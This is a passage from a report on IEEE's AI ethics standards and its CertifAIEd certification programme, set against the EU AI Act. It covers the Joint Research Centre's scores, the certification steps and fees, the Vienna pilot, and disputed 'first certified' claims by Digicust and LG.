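3. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal.

If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company may use an IEEE standard instead. But it gets no presumption from doing so, and has to show how its system meets each requirement.

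IEEE is not one of the three European organisations, so its work can become part of a harmonised standard only if they adopt it or borrow from it. Their cooperation agreements with ISO and IEC make it easier for them to adopt ISO and IEC standards. This could help IEEE 7000-2021, which ISO and IEC have already adopted. The transparency and privacy standards do not have that advantage.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply two or three years later. A Joint Research Centre brief on the Act reported that CEN and CENELEC were still drafting the standards. The law firm Burges Salmon said that their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had 37 activities under way and no set completion date. JTC 21 still had drafts out for comment in the summer of 2026, including the ISO and IEC document on nudging. Even once finished, that document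 would not give a presumption of conformity, because *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the Estonian standards body EVS, links it to no EU law.

Even a finished European standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act until its reference appears in the Official Journal. A company preparing for the Act should therefore check the Journal rather than a committee's work plan.

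### What the Joint Research Centre found

Soler Garrido and colleagues compared eight IEEE documents with the proposed Act: IEEE 7000, the draft transparency and bias standards, the recommended practice on well-being, a standard for evaluating deep learning, and three sets of certification criteria from the programme that became CertifAIEd. They did not examine 7002 or P7008.

Two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1. A score of 1 meant the document fully covered an article of the Act in the right amount of detail. The table shows their scores for four of the documents, with a dash where they gave no score.

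| Requirement in the proposed Act | 7000 | 7001 draft | 7003 draft (bias) | 7010 (well-being) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
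| Quality management | – | – | – | 0.12 |

The transparency standard did best on record-keeping, because its levels for accident investigators specify in some detail what a system should log. It scored only 0.22 on transparency, the lowest of the three documents scored on that requirement. The Act's article on transparency is largely about the instructions that come with a system, while 7001 is mostly about explaining the system's behaviour. On human oversight, the draft helped people to understand a system but gave less guidance on how to intervene and control it.

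Soler Garrido and colleagues also found that some of the highest levels in 7001 went beyond what the Act required and depended on experimental methods. A company preparing for the Act may therefore benefit more from a good log at level 3 than from an ambitious "what if" function.

IEEE 7000 impressed the reviewers because it leads to traceable requirements for a particular product. But it concentrates on the early stages of design, whereas the Act requires risk management throughout a system's life, including after it goes on sale. The values an organisation chooses may also not match the risks the Act covers. The draft on bias filled an important gap in existing standards, although it needed more guidance on choosing measures and thresholds. The well-being indicators were better at detecting broad trends than faults in a single product.

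The review recommended that European standards bodies use the IEEE material, particularly on bias and record-keeping, but it did not recommend treating any of the documents as sufficient. The scores are only indicative, and they apply to the proposed Act and, for 7001 and 7003, to draft standards. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that a company following the standard meets three-quarters of the law's current requirements.

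### Documented use of the transparency and privacy standards

The Joint Research Centre, a public body, has studied 7001 closely, but its review is advice to standards bodies, not a decision to require the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes 7001 among the standards relevant to judging whether autonomous systems deserve trust, and describes its use for both specification and assessment. Neither work describes a developer applying the standard to a product on the market, and Winfield and colleagues' toy and vacuum cleaner are fictional.

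IEEE SA describes the kinds of organisation that are "candidate users" of 7002 but does not name any that have adopted it. A buyer who hears that a supplier follows 7001 should ask to see records of the level reached for each of the five groups, with the evidence. If the supplier is said to follow 7002, the buyer should ask to see the impact assessment and checklists.

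## Certifying an AI system under CertifAIEd, and how many have done so

CertifAIEd certifies individual AI systems, whether an organisation sells them or uses them itself. Assessors check each system against up to four suites of criteria, covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. They use only the suites relevant to that system, so two systems can carry the same mark after very different assessments.

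### From enquiry to certificate

An authorised assessor guides the applicant through the first three phases. A separate authorised certifier then decides whether to grant the mark. The table follows IEEE's guide for applicants.

| Phase | What IEEE's assessor or certifier does | What the applicant does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | The assessor discusses goals, timetable and budget | Describes the system and how it will operate | An agreed scope |
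| Ethical profiling | The assessor works out with the applicant which values the system affects, and how strongly | Agrees the profile with the assessor | An ethical risk profile and a choice of criteria suites |
| Assessment | The assessor selects and explains the criteria and comments on the evidence | Collects the evidence | A Case for Ethics, which the applicant submits |
| Certification | The certifier reviews the Case for Ethics and writes a report | Receives the report, which may suggest improvements | A certificate, the mark and an entry in IEEE's registry |

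Profiling has a large effect on the later work because a lower risk rating means fewer criteria. The applicant helps decide that rating, and the assessor comments on the evidence before the applicant submits it. The certifier's review is therefore the main safeguard against a lenient assessment.

The whole process has no fixed price. IEEE says the cost and duration depend on the size and scope of the system.

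### What the accountability criteria require

According to IEEE, volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as law, computing, safety and auditing developed the specification for accountability, one of the criteria suites, in 16 workshops. They looked for drivers, which make an organisation more accountable, and inhibitors, which hinder accountability even when people mean well.

| Factor | Type | Some of the evidence required |
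|---|---|---|
| Organisational governance | Driver | A chart of who is responsible for what, including in the supply chain |
| Clarity of operations | Driver | Design specifications and operating manuals |
| Human oversight | Driver | A procedure for human intervention, and managers' approval of the intended use |
| User interactions | Driver | Ways to opt out and to challenge a decision |
| Upholding an ethical profile | Driver | A register of ethical issues, audit reports and interviews with staff |
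| Random and systematic errors | Inhibitor | Records of tests and incidents, and an emergency procedure |
| Rubber stamping | Inhibitor | Minutes of board meetings on ethics, and questionnaires from business partners |
| Inadequate records | Inhibitor | Logs of who did what with the system, and when |

Each factor leads to an ethical foundational requirement, with a list of evidence and a pass mark. For an inhibitor, the applicant must show that it keeps the problem under control. One inhibitor is rubber stamping, which means doing the minimum needed to look ethical. Most of the evidence for this requirement consists of the applicant's own documents, so a determined applicant could pass while still doing only the minimum, although the questionnaires from outsiders are harder to fake.

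A low-impact system has to meet the fewest requirements, a medium-impact system more, and a high-impact system all of them. A system counts as high-impact if it is likely to harm people's health, safety, privacy or welfare. Some requirements are mandatory ("normative") and others only recommended ("instructive").

The specification also names the duty holders for each requirement. These may be the developer, the integrator who combines components into a complete system, the operator, the maintainer or the regulator. One organisation can have several of these roles. End users are stakeholders but have no duties. A company that builds a service on another firm's AI model would be an integrator. It could use the supplier's certificate as evidence, but would usually remain responsible for the whole system.

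IEEE states that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It publishes only the upper level of the criteria, the eight factors above. Assessors use a second, more detailed level that is not in this document. All eight published requirements are labeled high-impact, so they do not show what a low-impact system has to do.

### Scoring one requirement

Assessors normally score each requirement from 1 to 5:

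- 1: does not meet the requirements
- 2: needs improvement
- 3: meets the baseline requirements
- 4: sustains them
- 5: excels them

The usual pass mark is 3, but it can be higher where a failure would be especially serious. The assessor also records whether there are any critical findings.

A hypothetical bank that uses an AI system to decide on small loans illustrates the requirement on user interactions. The bank has to show that customers know about the AI before they use the service, and that they can opt out, challenge a decision, understand the terms and look back at earlier interactions. Its website has a notice about the AI, a box for customers to tick and a button for reaching a member of staff. But customers who want to challenge a decision can only write to a general complaints address, and the bank sets no deadline for a reply.

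An assessor could reasonably give this a 2, because under the requirement users must be able to challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently". The bank might then add an appeal form, a named reviewer and a ten-day deadline, and get a 3. But a more lenient assessor could have given a 3 the first time, since the listed evidence for challenging decisions is only a "mechanism" for doing so. The list has no specific item for looking back at earlier interactions, so the bank might pass without offering this.

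The overall score combines results from the unpublished lower level, and someone who sees only a certificate cannot recalculate it. The specification does not explain how "meets" differs from "sustains".

### The Vienna pilot

The first real-world test of CertifAIEd ended in 2021. The applicant was Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that provides energy, public transport and other services to more than two million customers. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, wrote IEEE SA's account of the pilot.

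The company's energy business, Wien Energie, received more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Skimming each one and assigning it to one of about 15 categories took up one person's entire working day. The company trained a system to do this sorting automatically, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already sorted by hand. Staff still read every email afterwards and decided how to reply.

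The company first explained the system to a panel of five IEEE experts. The experts rated how likely the system was to undermine each of 26 values, including dignity, trust and freedom from discrimination. They concluded that the overall risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant of the four suites.

Even this low-risk system had to meet 43 accountability criteria, some technical, such as error analysis and reducing false positives, and some organisational, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference". The company submitted a 150-page Case for Ethics with software details, screenshots, minutes of meetings and descriptions of people's roles. The experts commented on how far the company met each criterion and what it could improve, and IEEE SA confirmed that the system deserved certification.

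The low rating seems reasonable, since a mistake would usually just send an email to the wrong team. But the account gives no error rate for the system and does not list the 26 values or the 43 criteria. A reader considering the programme asked for both lists in a comment. Schabus judged the scrutiny sufficient to protect the people affected, but he worked for the successful applicant and was writing on the website of the organisation that was testing its own new programme.

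The certificate also covers less than some readers may assume. IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, the programme's main page, quotes Vienna's deputy director general citing data security and data protection as the reason for seeking certification. He may have meant the email sorter, but its pilot did not use the privacy suite.

### Credentials and fees for assessors

IEEE now separates people who have learned the method from people who may use it to assess products. The fees below come from IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Professional Certification* and *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*.

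| Credential | Main conditions | Fees in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Certified professional | At least one year of work experience with AI, a course and an exam | Exam and certificate: 499 for IEEE members, 649 for others. Self-study course: 699 or 799 |
| Lead assessor | A further practical course | No price on these two pages |
| Licensed assessor | The lead assessor credential and an application | 999 a year |

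A professional who studies alone pays 1,198 dollars as an IEEE member or 1,448 as a non-member. Retaking the exam costs another 299 dollars. Training partners set their own prices for live online courses. In Europe, IEEE puts the typical cost of training at 1,083 euros. The certificate lasts three years.

IEEE's course for lead assessors, offered through training providers, centres on a mock assessment. Participants work with the full criteria suites and play the roles of lead assessor and subject expert, according to IEEE SA's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*

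IEEE SA's older *Certificate of Recognition* for authorised assessors was valid for two years and allowed the holder to carry out profiling and assessment. The new professional certificate is evidence of training, and its holder must take further steps to become a licensed assessor.

### The "Assessed with" logo

A licensed assessor can review a product and submit the result to IEEE for a separate registry of assessed products. The logo for this service reads "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE SA calls the assessment a "basic review" and says it does not meet the requirements for certification.

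The company pays $499 a year for each listing. It can later upgrade to full certification for a one-time fee of $2,999, minus the listing fee. Both the logo and the full mark use the CertifAIEd name, so a buyer could easily confuse them. A supplier with the full mark should be able to show a product certificate and its entry in the registry of certified products.

### How many people hold a credential

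IEEE SA's current registry of certified professionals lists about 240 people. Nineteen entries have a "Yes" for any further qualification, so at most 19 people on the list are licensed assessors.

IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* (2024) reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. A later list in IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™*, still online in July 2026, had about 305 names, including about 143 lead assessors.

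IEEE changed the credentials and the lists count different things, so the drop from 305 to 240 does not necessarily mean that people are leaving. Many people are on both lists, so adding the totals would count them twice. CertifAIEd has trained far more people than there are publicly known certified products.

### Three certified products and their claims to be first

IEEE SA keeps its registry of certified products on its *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* page. At least three systems have the full mark, according to certificates and announcements. The registry may include others that nobody has announced.

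| System | Applicant | Assessor | Year | What it was first to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sorter | Wiener Stadtwerke | Panel of five IEEE experts | 2021 | Complete a real-world test of the programme |
| DEXTER IDP | Digicust | TÜV SÜD | 2024 | Receive a CertifAIEd certificate through TÜV SÜD |
| ThinQ ON | LG Electronics | LG AI Research | 2025 | Earn the mark in South Korea |

IEEE calls Vienna the first city worldwide to earn the mark, which fits the other evidence, although the applicant was a city-owned company.

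Digicust is an Austrian start-up that automates customs clearance. The testing company TÜV SÜD (2024) announced Digicust's certificate in October 2024 as its first under the scheme. On its product page, *24/7 AI Customs Clearance*, Digicust advertises the "world's first comprehensive" certificate of this kind. It may have included "comprehensive" to allow for Vienna, where the assessment covered only accountability.

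ThinQ ON, a hub that controls household appliances and talks to users with generative AI, received the CertifAIEd mark in September 2025. LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2025) calls it the first AI product in the world, and the first product from any private company, to receive the mark. IEEE SA's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* repeats the claim that it was the first AI product in the world to receive it.

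These claims are wrong as worded. Digicust is a private company, and IEEE SA's certificate for DEXTER IDP, *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, describes it as a certified product. LG may have meant the first physical device or the first consumer product, but neither LG nor IEEE SA says so.

LG AI Research also claims that the mark shows ThinQ ON's ethical risks "are blocked in advance". But the accountability specification is based on the assumption that AI systems will always make some errors and that organisations need a way to deal with them. IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability in the Digicust certificate. That certificate applies to one version of the software, 06.2024, so a buyer of a later version should ask whether anyone has assessed the changes.

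### How independent the assessment is

LG AI Research carried out the detailed assessment of ThinQ ON and had an obvious interest in a pass, because it belongs to the same group as LG Electronics. When it became an IEEE assessment partner in 2024, before the assessment, it announced that it would give priority to products from LG affiliates and global partners. It later credited the ThinQ ON result to "close collaboration" between the two companies.

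IEEE SA says it verified the result through an independent review in several stages, rather than relying on the assessor's word. LG AI Research says there were three stages.

This is a real safeguard, because someone outside LG could have refused the mark. But the certifier mainly reviews the Case for Ethics and related material, which the applicant prepared with the assessor's help. A reviewer can spot weak evidence more easily than a risk that nobody wrote down. The assessor also influences the risk profile, which sets the criteria for the rest of the assessment.

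LG AI Research's report gives a short summary for each of the four suites but no scores. For example, under algorithmic bias it mentions adaptation to Korean and plans to reflect regional differences as the product expands abroad. A customer outside South Korea would want to know whether LG has carried out those plans.

IEEE has an interest in the outcome too. It promotes the programme through its partners, and in 2024 its managing director for standards praised LG's commitment to use the certification across its product lines. The assessor and the client were more clearly separate in the Digicust case, because TÜV SÜD is an outside testing company. The mark does not show whether an outside firm or a sister company did the assessment, so buyers would need to ask.

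### Comparison with ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. A certificate shows that an auditor has checked these, while the CertifAIEd mark applies to a particular AI system.

LG Electronics had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by February 2024, more than a year before the mark for ThinQ ON. LG (2024) reported that the assessment covered areas including AI policy, risk management, ethical compliance and transparency. According to a footnote in LG Electronics' *Company Has Established a Comprehensive, Ethically-responsible Management System*, the certificate covers only products made at two plants in Changwon, South Korea.

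LG's case shows that CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 can complement each other, but it doesn't show which is more widely used. Comparing the number of certificates would be misleading, because one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can cover the management of many products.

### Newer schemes for children's products and trust ratings

In 2026 the CertifAIEd family also included a certification programme for AI products that children use or are likely to use. IEEE SA's *Responsible AI for Children* describes an assessment that runs from governance and risk analysis to updates and the product's retirement, and covers age checks, privacy and stakeholder involvement. The programme draws on IEEE 2089, a standard for age-appropriate design, and on the value-based method of IEEE 7000. IEEE SA calls the assessment a foundation for "potential certification", so a company may have gone through it without earning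 a certificate.

The Joint Specification is an attempt to combine CertifAIEd with other European schemes. IEEE SA published version 1.0 in November 2024 with the German engineering association VDE, the French association Positive AI and the French research institute IRT SystemX. It grades an AI system on six principles instead of giving a single pass or fail, and it was meant to become the basis of an "AI Trust label". IEEE SA reported that MISSION KI, a German government-backed initiative, had used it to develop quality and testing standards.

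The partners then gave the specification to IEEE to turn into a formal standard, P8000.1. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE 8000 Working Group*, this draft has seven scores, including one for accountability, which was not among the original six principles. The working group approved a first version on 22 April 2026. IEEE SA's *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness* still lists the standard as in development. It gives the project's authorisation date as 4 June 2026, probably because IEEE renewed the authorisation.
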